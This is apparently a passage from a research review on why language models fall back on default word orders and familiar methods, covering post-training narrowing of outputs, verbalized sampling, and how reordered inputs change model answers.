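Current models are much stronger than o1 and may get nearly everything right on the original tasks. That wouldn't show that the effect is gone, because o1 also seemed to sort equally well in either direction until the lists got harder.

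### Preference or inability

A simpler explanation for failures on Ordered CommonGen is that sentences in unusual orders are hard to write. Starting with *water* and ending with *dog* takes planning, and a model that picks one token at a time can easily get stuck. On this view, the model falls back on the usual sentence because it can't find another one. Sakai and colleagues draw on both explanations. They attribute the repeated sentences to orders that are frequent in the training text, but they also take the low scores as evidence that models have limited ability to combine familiar words in new ways.

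Zhang and colleagues provide some support for the second view. The order that human writers chose gave the best sentences with every model they tried, and larger models based on GPT-3 weren't necessarily better than much smaller ones. However, a score based on similarity to human sentences tends to favor the human order, so this is weak evidence that other orders are harder.

The two explanations make different predictions:

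| Test | If the model prefers the default | If the model can't write the requested order |
|---|---|---|
| Give it a task where it doesn't need to invent anything | It still makes errors, mostly towards the usual order | The errors largely disappear |
| State the instruction more clearly | It follows the order more often | Little changes |
| Sample many answers | The requested order turns up now and then | The requested order hardly ever turns up |
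| Compare the probabilities of a correct sentence and the default | The default is more probable | The correct sentence may be more probable |

In the reversal task, GPT-4 failed on 47% of the shuffled sentences even though it didn't have to compose anything. This is good evidence that difficulty with composing doesn't fully explain why models fail to follow a requested order. Ordered CommonGen provides similar evidence. Giving models an example sentence that works for any four words removed the need for planning, but most models still did worse with it. Neither result rules out every kind of inability. Copying scrambled words accurately is also a skill, and a model might lose its place more easily when the text is unpredictable.

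GPT-4o can write out a cipher's rule correctly and still fail to apply it. Musawi and Lu asked it to write a table of which letter stands for which before answering. Nearly all the tables were usable, and every usable one was correct. Yet with a shift of 3, only 6% of its answers for nonsense words were right, compared with 80% for English (these figures combine encoding and decoding). With a shift of 6, only 10% were right even for English. So many errors despite correct tables suggest that GPT-4o has trouble carrying out the steps, and its preference for English can't explain all of them.

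On the second prediction, adding the phrase "in the specified order" more than doubled GPT-4o's ordered coverage. The phrase doesn't help with writing the sentences, so GPT-4o must already have been able to write many of them in the right order. This doesn't show whether it could have written the ones it still got wrong. Inability is a more plausible explanation for smaller models, which the phrase hardly helped, particularly when they also left out words. A preference about order doesn't obviously explain why a model would omit *water* altogether.

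Some strong preferences are easy to override. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to pick one of two words at random, with a stated probability for the first. At 50%, it chose "sun" over "moon" 98% of the time. At 49%, it picked the second word every time, for every pair of words. That was also wrong, because the first word should still have come up nearly half the time. But a change of one percentage point in the prompt was enough to move the model from 98% for one word to at least 99% for the other, a shift of more than 8 nats in log-odds.

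Both answers in that experiment are single common words, so the model could easily produce either. If a preference of nearly 50 to 1 is so easy to override there, word order on Ordered CommonGen is probably harder to change partly because the sentence is harder to write. Models may also be better at identifying which word a prompt favors than which sentence matches a list of four.

The third and fourth predictions are still untested on Ordered CommonGen. Comparing probabilities would be the most informative test, and it would be fairly easy because the 36 models have between them already written a correct sentence for every list. For each prompt a model failed on, a researcher could compare the probabilities it assigns to its own wrong sentence and to another model's correct one. If the wrong sentence is more probable, the instruction was too weak to overcome the preference, whereas if the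 correct one is more probable, the model missed it because it generates one token at a time. The borrowed sentence might be clumsy, so it would be fairer to try several and use the most probable one.

Repeating the calculation without "in the specified order" would show how many nats the phrase changes the result by. The method also works on models that have only been pretrained, because it doesn't require them to generate text. Comparing these models with their post-trained versions would show whether post-training strengthens the effect of the instruction, the default, or both.

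## Whether post-training narrows the choice of order

Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so it should help when a prompt asks for an unusual order. But it could also strengthen the default order, because much of it rewards text that people like, and people tend to like what sounds familiar. Most of the relevant evidence comes from research on mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving a few typical answers even though many others would be acceptable.

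### Why raters might favor the usual order

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace mode collapse to typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar-sounding text among answers of equal quality. They looked for this bias in HelpSteer, a dataset of model responses that people rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. For 6,874 pairs of responses with the same prompt and the same correctness rating, they calculated each response's probability under two base models. The more probable response tended to be rated more helpful.

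Two equally correct responses can still differ in clarity, and a language model probably assigns higher probability to the clearer one. Some of the measured bias could therefore be a reasonable preference for better writing. The same doubt applies to order, since most readers would prefer "The dog jumped off the dock into the water" to the reversed version if nobody had asked for a particular order.

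### How a small bonus changes the odds

Developers often train a reward model to predict human ratings, then train the language model to earn high rewards. If the raters have a typicality bias, the reward includes a bonus for responses that were already probable:

reward = true quality + α × log P_base(response | prompt)

P_base is the probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias. The training also penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, and a number β sets the size of this penalty. Mathematically, the ideal result of such training multiplies each starting probability by e^(reward ÷ β) and rescales everything to add up to one. The bonus contributes e^(α × log P_base ÷ β), which is the same as P_base raised to the power α/β. Combining this with the P_base that was already there gives:

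P_trained ∝ P_base^γ × e^(true quality ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Any typicality bias raises γ above 1, which makes probable responses even more probable relative to others of the same quality.

Suppose a prompt doesn't specify an order, and the base model uses the usual order 80% of the time and an equally good one 20% of the time, which gives odds of 4 to 1. If α is twice β, then γ is 3 and the odds after training are 4³, or 64 to 1. The usual order then appears more than 98% of the time, although the training had nothing to do with order.

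The value 3 is only an example. Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, but they used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole response. β also varies between training runs, so these estimates don't give a value of γ for any real model.

More importantly, the 64-to-1 result depends on the two orders being equally good. When a user has asked for a specific order, a sentence in the default order is a worse response, and a sensible reward reflects that. Taking logarithms gives:

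default's lead after training = γ × default's lead before training − (requested order's advantage in quality ÷ β)

Both leads are measured with the instruction in the prompt. If the default starts 2 nats ahead and there is no typicality bias, the reward for following the instruction must contribute more than 2 nats to put the requested order first. With γ = 3, it must contribute more than 6 nats. Typicality bias therefore makes an unusual order harder to teach, but a large enough reward for following instructions can still outweigh it.

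Raising response probabilities to a power γ above 1 works like lowering the temperature, and it never changes which response is the most probable. If the requested order is 2 nats below the default in log-probability, a γ of 3 reduces its chance of being sampled from 12% to 0.2%. If it is 1 nat above the default, its chance rises from 73% to 95%. Typicality bias alone would thus make a model more likely to produce whichever order it already favors, whether or not that is the requested one.

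### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also propose verbalized sampling, a way to get more varied answers without retraining. They prompt the model to give five responses, each with a probability, and to sample them either from the full range of possible responses or only from unlikely ones (with probabilities below 10%).

The idea is that the most typical answer to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, while the most typical answer to a request for several jokes with probabilities is a varied set. When asked to name a US state, models kept answering with a few such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for states with probabilities, the probabilities it gave, averaged over ten trials, were close to each state's frequency in a large collection of training text.

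On poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one response at a time. Human raters also judged pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One response per request | Several responses per request | Several responses with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
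| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for several at once. Asking for probabilities as well mattered more for poems and stories, but it may not help at all with simple factual questions that have many correct answers. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 93% of the answers when the prompt asked for all of them and 78% with the original verbalized sampling prompt, with up to 100 answers allowed.

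Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tried the method on character names in stories by 20 models. Each model wrote a story with placeholders for the names, then proposed several sets of names with probabilities. This reduced the chance that two characters had the same name by 89% on average. Banning the most overused names was much less effective because the models began overusing other names.

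Post-trained models can evidently still produce many of the answers they rarely give, so it is more plausible that they could also produce unusual orders. But nearly any answer was acceptable in these tests, whereas a user who wants "water" before "dog" needs a sentence with that particular order, and five varied sentences might all lack it.

### How narrow the outputs are

The narrowing can be extreme. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose a number from 1 to 5 with equal probability. Even at a temperature of 1, it gave the same number 94% of the time. It picked 7 in 97% of its choices from 1 to 10 and 42 in 78% of its choices from 1 to 100. When it chose letters, the most common one, G, came up only 47% of the time. When the prompt ruled out 42, it picked 37 in just over half of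 its answers.

Stories show the same kind of repetition. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four small models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Ai2, using prompts such as "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. Just over half mentioned a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias. That name was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of contemporary novels.

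Hamilton and Mimno then searched the public training data of Ai2's OLMo 3. The 11 words were rare in the pretraining text and fairly rare in post-training, where 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained at least one. The rate was 3% among stories in the example answers, 8% in the preference data and 11% in the data for the final stage of reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards. Preference training is therefore a possible cause, but about two-thirds of the 3,053 stories were in the example answers, which had far more stories overall. Hamilton and Mimno also counted only the preferred response in each preference pair. If the rejected responses mention lighthouses just as often, the pairs would not train the model to favor lighthouses.

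Typicality bias doesn't easily explain why models write about lighthouse keepers called Elias, since such characters are not typical of novels or web text. A small amount of post-training data may have created the habit. Some default orders could have a similar origin, in which case they wouldn't match the most common order in pretraining text.

Other evidence of narrowing depends on how researchers measure similarity. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each of 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times. They turned every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71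 and 0.82.

These figures are less striking with a fairer comparison. Jiang and colleagues used responses to unrelated requests as a reference, which had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so there was some real repetition, but much of the similarity came from answering the same request.

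Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared it to a river. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

Embeddings are a poor way to study order. "The boy kicked the ball" and "The ball was kicked by the boy" mean nearly the same thing, so they may get a high similarity score even though the boy and the ball appear in the opposite order.

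### Which stage narrows them

If typicality bias were the main cause, most of the narrowing should happen when a model learns from preferences. Two studies tested this by measuring diversity after each stage of training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues used poems by Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model whose checkpoints (copies saved during training) are public. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) used 15 tasks and two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. The table shows what percentage of the base model's diversity remained.

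| Model | After example answers | After preferences | After rewards for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 46 | 24 | not given |
| Olmo 3 Think | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 62 | 39 | 34 |

Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 Think lost more than half of their diversity before any preference training. Preference training had a larger effect in Olmo 3 Instruct, but training on example answers still accounted for the largest loss. The source of those answers seems to matter, as Think's came from only two models and Instruct's came from a wider range. Karouzos and colleagues can't isolate the effect of the source, because Instruct's training started from the Think model, which had already been trained on examples.

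Jang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked models to choose among options with stated probabilities. They measured the mismatch by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to match those probabilities. For OLMo-2, an earlier Ai2 model, the distance rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after training with rewards for correct answers. It was also higher in a post-trained Mistral model (0.45) than in its base version (0.20), even though the post-trained model is described as having had no preference stage. So typicality bias in human ratings can't be the whole explanation, although whoever wrote the example answers may also have favored typical text.

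More training doesn't always narrow a model's outputs. After a great deal of further pretraining, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder was slightly closer to the requested probabilities than the Qwen2.5 base model, while the instruction-tuned version was much further away. Olmo 3 models that went straight from the base model to training with rewards, without first training on example answers or preferences, kept an average of 93% of the base model's diversity.

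Losing diversity can also be an improvement, because some of a base model's variety consists of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only the correct outputs, 83% of the drop in diversity remained on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming problems.

Post-trained models are not always less varied than people. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, started with four instruction-tuned models and compared the average similarity between two model answers to the same prompt with that between two human answers. On survey questions, three of the models' answers were 1.6 to 2.9 times as similar to each other as people's were. On programming problems, the ratio ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models' solutions were more varied than the human ones.

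### Habits that post-training may only reveal

The habit could also exist before post-training and become visible only when the model learns to give answers. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 base model on about a thousand example answers. Thirty of them were metaphors, but none of these was about the topics in the later test or used the comparisons that the model came to favor. The trained model still had a favorite comparison for four of the five test topics. It can't have learned these favorites from the example metaphors, so they probably came from pretraining.

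Fortier and colleagues then tried to make the model favor new metaphors. They added one metaphor per topic to the examples, such as one comparing time to a sandwich. When they tested the model with the same request, it never used the food comparisons, and 48% of its metaphors about time involved a river. Adding a comparison the model already favored sharply raised its share, to between 48% and 92% depending on the topic. The model did start using the sandwich comparison once the examples included five to seven copies of it.

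They also report that base models converge on favored answers under some prompts, even before post-training. If order works the same way, post-training would strengthen a model's existing defaults and seldom create new ones. The example of Elias and his lighthouse suggests that it may sometimes create new ones anyway.

The prompt format also affects how varied a model's outputs are. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests with and without the chat template, the markers that show who is speaking. Outputs were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. Each model's parameters were the same both times, so the template must have caused the difference. Post-training probably teaches a model to associate the template with a certain kind of answer.

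One of the nine tasks was CommonGen, the basis of Ordered CommonGen. The plain request gave more varied sentences for four of the five models and slightly less varied ones for Llama-3-8B. Yun and colleagues measured differences in meaning and didn't ask for any particular order, so the result doesn't show that removing the template would help a model follow a requested order. Removing it might even hurt, since models in a separate experiment did worse on IFEval when the prompt format didn't match the one they had trained on.

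### One prompt repeated, or many prompts that differ

Nearly all of these studies repeat one prompt and check whether the answers vary. Default-order bias is about what happens when the prompts ask for different orders. A model can do badly on one test and perfectly on the other. Imagine three models that always use all four words, and give each of them one request 24 times, then all 24 possible requests once:

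| Model | Different orders when one request is repeated | Different orders across 24 requests | Ordered coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes the same correct sentence for a given request | 1 | 24 | 100% |
| Picks an order at random and ignores the request | about 15 | about 15 | about 4% |
| Always writes the same sentence for every request | 1 | 1 | about 4% |

The first model has completely collapsed by the usual measure, but it follows every instruction. The second produces diverse outputs but is useless for this task. Only the third behaves like Gemma2-2B in the dog and dock example.

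Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it always answered A. When they swapped the percentages, it always answered B. Its answers to each prompt had collapsed to a single option, but it still responded to the change in the instruction.

The Ordered CommonGen results are also evidence against the idea that post-training simply causes default-order bias. The models that are generally best at following instructions tended to keep the requested order most often, and better post-training probably explains Llama3.3-70B's lead over Llama3.1-70B. The base models in the pilot study couldn't do the task at all. Without post-training, a model might have a weaker default order and still be worse at producing the order a user wants.

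### Separating the default from the instruction

Researchers could settle the question by comparing the probabilities of sentences in the default order and the requested order at every checkpoint of a single model, with and without "in the specified order" in the prompt. This would separate the strength of the default from the effect of the phrase.

Suppose that the default is 5 nats ahead in the base model without the phrase and that the phrase reduces this by 3. Different effects of post-training would then produce different results, such as these invented ones:

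| What post-training does | Default's lead without the phrase | Effect of the phrase | Default's lead with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Makes all probable responses more probable (γ = 3) | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Strengthens only the default | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Strengthens only the instruction | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| Strengthens both, but the instruction more | 10 | 14 | −4 |

In the last row, post-training doubles the strength of the default, but the model still switches to the requested order. Ordered coverage alone couldn't distinguish this case from the one in the row above, and measuring diversity on one repeated prompt wouldn't show the effect of the phrase.

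Karouzos and colleagues used a similar design, testing a base model and its successors on the same tasks, but they measured diversity rather than order. The Olmo 3 checkpoints they used are public and would suit this experiment well. Researchers should score the post-trained checkpoints both with and without the chat template, because the template alone can change the probabilities.

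## Input orders that models handle better than others

A model's answer can also change when its input is reordered, even if the meaning stays the same. Evidence that models handle familiar input orders better would suggest that this problem and default-order bias have a common cause.

### Counting flips

Researchers calculate the flip rate in more than one way. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, used six orders per question and counted every question whose answer changed at all:

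flip rate = questions that get more than one answer across the orders ÷ all questions

In multiple-choice questions, they compared the content of the chosen options, because the letter of the right answer changes when the options move.

Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, instead counted the pairs of orders that produce different answers. Suppose a model answers "Anna" under five orders and "Ben" under the sixth. The first method counts the question as a full flip. The second gives 33%, because 5 of the 15 pairs of orders produce different answers. Trying more orders can raise the first figure but not lower it, so it isn't comparable between studies that use different numbers of orders.

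Some flips have nothing to do with order. If a model answers "Anna" 95% of the time and "Ben" 5% of the time at random, six runs will include both answers about 26% of the time. Paruchuri and colleagues therefore also ran one unchanged prompt six times and subtracted the flips they saw there:

flips due to order ≈ flip rate across six orders − flip rate for one order repeated six times

They did this for two Gemini models at a temperature of 0. The results for two sets of medical questions, in percent, were:

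| What they reordered | Model | Six orders | One order repeated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Images | Gemini-Flash 3 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Passages of evidence | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| Passages of evidence | Gemini-Flash 3 | 21 | 15 | 6 |

Even at temperature 0, companies' servers don't always return the same result for the same input. In three of the four rows, more than half of the flips would have happened without any reordering. The correction is rough and may understate the effect of order, because a question that flips on repetition can't also be counted as flipped by reordering.

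The study has no such correction at a temperature of 0 for its other 16 models. The researchers ran twelve of these, all open models, on their own hardware with greedy decoding, so most of the flips in those twelve probably come from the order.

### Five kinds of reordering

Paruchuri and colleagues tested 18 models that accept both images and text in May 2026. The table shows uncorrected flip rates, in percent, for five of them and the average for all 18.

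| Model | Answer options | Passages of evidence | Ranked documents | Images | Text and images mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 11 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 24 | 11 | 13 | 26 | 17 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 9 | 23 | 26 | 15 | 24 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 27 | 34 | 29 | 26 | 38 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 79 | 72 | 41 | 35 | 84 | 62 |
| All 18 models | 36 | 41 | 26 | 24 | 50 | 35 |

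The figures for mixed text and images are the least certain, because another language model had to judge whether long answers meant the same thing. To test image order, Paruchuri and colleagues had to drop 52 of the 70 questions in one dataset because those questions referred to images by position. Reordering the images changes the right answer to a question about "the second image", so a changed answer there isn't an error.

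More capable models changed their answers less often when the input was reordered, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Part of this correlation follows by definition, since a model that answers a question correctly in every order never changes its answer. For the same reason, answers change less often on easier questions. When Gemini models chose a software tool for requests that clearly pointed to one, shuffling the tool descriptions changed the choice on none of 200 items. On a harder set, it changed the choice on more than half.

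Liu and colleagues tested ten decision models, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. Worst-case accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right under every order tried. For OpenAI's Decisions API, worst-case accuracy was 97.8% of average accuracy with 4 options, but only 44.2% with 151.

The size of that drop is misleading, because Liu and colleagues tried as many orders as there were options. If a model had an independent 1% chance of error under each order, the share it kept would fall from 97% with four orders to 22% with 151, even though reordering was no more harmful. Real errors aren't independent, but the measure still gets stricter as options are added, a problem that a pairwise flip rate avoids.

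Small effects can also add up over a series of decisions. On web tasks, the most stable of the ten models followed different paths under two orders 46.6% of the time by the tenth step. A chance of about 6% of diverging at each step would be enough to produce that.

### Flips without a favorite position

A model can have a high flip rate without preferring any position, such as the first option. For example, a model might be tested on four questions with four options each, with the right answer moved through all four positions. It might miss the first question only when the right answer is in position A, the second only in B, the third only in C and the fourth only in D. All four questions would flip, but the model would be right 75% of the time in every position.

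Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, measured both flip rate and position preference on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. They measured position preference as the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions, which is 0 in the example above. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on 22.5% of the questions but had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. When Llama-3.1-8B reasoned before answering, its standard deviation fell from 5.6 to 0.8 points, while its flip rate stayed almost the same (54.7% and 53.3%).

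Paruchuri and colleagues used three language models as judges to label the likely cause of 225 flips. Only 18% of the labels gave attachment to a position as the cause. Most of the labels were for cases where the model used the content to justify a different answer each time. This evidence is weak because the judges often disagreed and saw only short summaries of the answers, but it is consistent with Hanna and Feng's results.

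### First, middle or last

Some models have strong position preferences. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) tested three older models on choices between job applicants and between wall colors for a child's room, with every pair and triple shown in all possible orders. Each option appeared equally often in each position, so any advantage for a position had to come from the position itself.

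The models tended to choose the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. With three options and a temperature of 0, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle one for one group of colors.

Choosing the first option is harmless if the model considers both equally good. To find out whether it did, Yin and colleagues raised the temperature. They explain the idea with an invented example in which option a is worth 5 to the model, option b is worth 5.1 and coming first adds 0.2. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks whichever comes first:

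- a first: 5.2 against 5.1, so the model picks a
- b first: 5.3 against 5, so the model picks b

With some random variation, b wins more often overall because it depends less on its position to win. In the real tests at temperature 0, the models chose the same position at least 98% of the time for all 12 combinations of model and color quality. At temperature 1, eight of the 12 showed a clear preference for one color. Position had therefore often overridden a real preference, much as a strong default order can override an instruction.

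Newer models can be just as sensitive to order on long inputs. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 15 recent models 2,000 short texts and asked which of two labels, such as positive and negative, applied to more of them. The correct label always applied to 1,100 texts and the other to 900. Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between its best and worst order. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest gap, and Llama 4 Maverick's was about 90 points.

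Most models did best when the 1,100 majority texts came first, and over half did worst when those texts were in the middle. This may be because models often rely on the early texts. In 72% of the 222 reasoning traces that led to wrong answers, the model mainly mentioned texts from the beginning and typically stopped within the first 200. This shortcut works when the majority texts come first but fails when they come last, because the first 900 texts then all support the wrong answer.

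The test encouraged shortcuts by limiting models to 20,000 tokens of output, or ten per text. Two models failed to give a usable answer in about 90% or more of their runs. But input order still had a large effect when one Qwen model could write 100,000 tokens. It also had an effect with only 100 texts, even though the models mentioned nearly all of them in their reasoning.

Position is a convincing explanation here because the texts were independent and had no usual order. Three of the models were also tested on many versions with the texts shuffled within each label's block, and their accuracy did not change significantly.

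### Information in the order it is needed

A familiar order might help a model in a different way. Schrader and colleagues' models recalled lists less completely after a shuffled start, and BART wrote better sentences when given words in a natural order. When a model has to reason from facts, the most helpful order seems to be the order in which the solution uses them.

In 2024, Xinyun Chen and others showed that language models solved logic puzzles best when the premises followed the order of the proof. Shuffling the premises could lower accuracy by more than 30%, according to a summary of their work in *Order Matters!* (Rafi, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

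Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Verbalization*, first tested this with Befunge, an obscure programming language whose programs don't have to run from left to right. For example, the program `<@,,"bar"` begins with an arrow that sends execution to the right-hand end. From there it runs leftward, stores r, a and b, and prints the last two letters in reverse order, which gives "ba". GPT-4o predicted the output of 200 short programs for each of five patterns of movement. It did best when programs ran only from left to right and much worse when they started from the right-hand end.

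Programs that run from left to right are more familiar to models, but they may also be easier to follow because models produce text in that direction. Tests with Befunge can't separate these two explanations.

Zhou and colleagues then studied mathematics problems whose solutions use the information in a different order from the text. GPT-4o rewrote each problem twice, once in the order of the solution and once in reverse. For example, a problem might ask how many apples Anna has left if she sells half of them after picking 12 in the morning and 8 in the afternoon. The version in solution order would mention the 12 and the 8 first and the sale last.

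When a problem gave information in the order the solution uses it, models were more likely to answer correctly in most of their attempts. This held for GPT-3.5 on two easier tests and for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME, a difficult math competition. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems at least once in several attempts, but its answers became only slightly more consistent.

Something other than habit could explain this. The order of the solution hints at what to do first, which would probably help a person too. Rewriting may also have made some problems clearer, since GPT-4o did slightly better on the reversed AIME problems than on the originals.

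Random reordering can also lower accuracy. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) tested models on school arithmetic problems in Hindi and Malayalam and found drops of about 3 to 33 points. A random order can break up both a familiar sequence and a useful one, so these drops don't show whether the models had relied on the order being familiar or on it being useful.

### When the prompt supplies the default order

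Zhou and colleagues suggest that models struggle because they tend to discuss information in the order the prompt gives it. To test this without real mathematics, they wrote nonsense problems with made-up terms and compared the order of the terms in the problem and in the answer:

flexibility = changes needed to turn one order into the other ÷ length of the longer list

A change means adding, removing or replacing a term. If the problem has the order A, B, C, D and the answer has A, C, B, D, it takes two replacements to turn one into the other, so the flexibility is 2/4, or 0.5. A score of 0 means the model kept the order of the prompt. Across 12 models, flexibility correlated at 0.87 with rankings in mathematics and coding. Stronger models differ in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that flexibility makes them better at reasoning.

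Models also follow the prompt's order when they write about real things. In *Characterizing Positional Bias in Large Language Models*, Schilcher, Karasin and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to describe six topics, including Albert Einstein and climate change, and tested all 720 orders of the list. Most models kept the list's order, although the prompt didn't require it.

Gemma 2 2B, the model in the dog and dock example, rearranged the topics the most and often grouped related ones. So the default order depends on the task as well as the model. The default is usually the prompt's order for separate descriptions and closer to normal word order for words in a sentence.

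### Hard rules first

When a prompt contains several rules, their order shouldn't matter either. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, gave six models instructions with seven rules each, such as limits on length or punctuation. They ranked the rules by how often models broke them and gave every order a score:

score = (pairs with the harder rule first − pairs with the easier rule first) ÷ all pairs

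With three rules in the order hard, easy, medium, the harder rule comes first in two of the three pairs, so the score is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. A score of 1 means the rules run from hardest to easiest, and −1 means the reverse.

Most models followed more rules when the hardest came first. For Llama3-8B, the share of rules followed, in percent, was:

| Type of rule | Easiest first | Hardest first |
|---|---|---|
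| Punctuation | 23.3 | 53.1 |
| Length | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| Language | 28.2 | 67.1 |
| Upper or lower case | 49.6 | 59.2 |
| Beginning or end of the answer | 62.9 | 57.4 |
| Keywords | 68.6 | 77.2 |
| Format | 71.1 | 78.0 |
| Content | 81.2 | 74.6 |
| All types | 53.3 | 61.0 |

The improvement looks less impressive when only answers that follow every rule are counted. Llama3-8B followed all seven rules 2.0% of the time with the easiest first and 3.5% with the hardest first. Order had a larger effect when a user added the rules one at a time in separate messages, changing the share of rules followed by about 25 percentage points for both Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B.

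There is no evidence here that "hardest first" is a familiar order, and people don't obviously write requests that way. A preference for early positions explains much of the table. Rules about punctuation and language are hard, so they move towards the front and gain 30 to 39 points. Rules about content are easy, so they move towards the end and lose 7 points. But rules about keywords and format also tend to move back, yet they gain 7 to 9 points, so position can't explain all the results.

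### The faulty method at the top of the list

Input order can greatly affect how well a model finds the cause of a software failure. Using 501 known faults in Java programs, Rafi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a failing test, its error trace and a list of the methods (named blocks of code) that had run, then asked for the ten most suspicious methods. The model ranked the faulty method first for 57.4% of the faults when it was at the top of the input list, but for only 19.4% when it was at the bottom.

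Even in the shortest quarter of the prompts, which averaged about six methods, accuracy fell from 79% to 44%, so long inputs weren't the only problem. The model also wasn't simply remembering well-known faults, because a gap of about 20 points remained after Rafi and colleagues renamed the methods and split the lists into groups of up to 50.

The 57% is unusual, because with the methods in random order, GPT-4o-mini put a faulty one at the top of its ranking for about 21% of the faults, nearly as low as when the faulty method came last in the input. Developers can't put the faulty method first because they don't know which one it is, but they can use an older fault-finding tool to sort the methods from most to least suspicious. Sorting with one such tool raised accuracy to 48%.

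Splitting the list into groups of ten reduced the gap between the best and worst orders to about 1 point. But accuracy in the best order also fell, from 55.5% with groups of 50 to 43.3% with groups of ten, so only part of that reduction is an improvement.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the faulty method's position from the effect of the order of the other methods. The good list had the faulty method first, followed by the others in the order in which the program called them. The bad list was the exact reverse, with the faulty method last. Keeping the faulty method in place and reversing only the others would show whether their order matters.

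### Testing sequence with position held fixed

Very simple questions could provide the cleanest test of how a familiar sequence affects models. In *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) asked seven open models whether a set of four elements contained a given word or number. They used 22 sets, tried every order of the elements and varied the wording, for more than 60 million questions.

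The models were right between 94.7% and 99.9% of the time, but reordering a set's members sometimes changed their answers. Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered that "East" wasn't in a set listed as hearts, clubs, spades, but answered incorrectly when the set was listed as hearts, spades, clubs. The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain the difference.

Hergert and colleagues report how often answers changed, but not which orders worked best. Some of their sets have an obvious canonical order, such as the four years of an American high school: freshman, sophomore, junior, senior. Researchers could ask models whether the set contains "sophomore", keeping that word in second place and trying all six orders of the other three, only one of which is canonical. If models were more accurate with the canonical order than with the other five across many such sets, the position of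 the queried word couldn't be the reason.

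## When a familiar way of solving a problem replaces the one requested

A classic puzzle starts with one pair of rabbits. Each pair takes a month to mature and then produces a new pair every month, so the number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...). Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, gave language models a version in which the first pair is permanently infertile. The number of pairs then stays at one, and a model that answered directly got this right. A reasoning model read "permanently" as "temporarily" and went back to the Fibonacci sequence.

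This looks like default-order bias on a larger scale, affecting the choice of method rather than the order. The model used its habitual method even though the prompt had ruled it out.

### Famous problems with one condition changed

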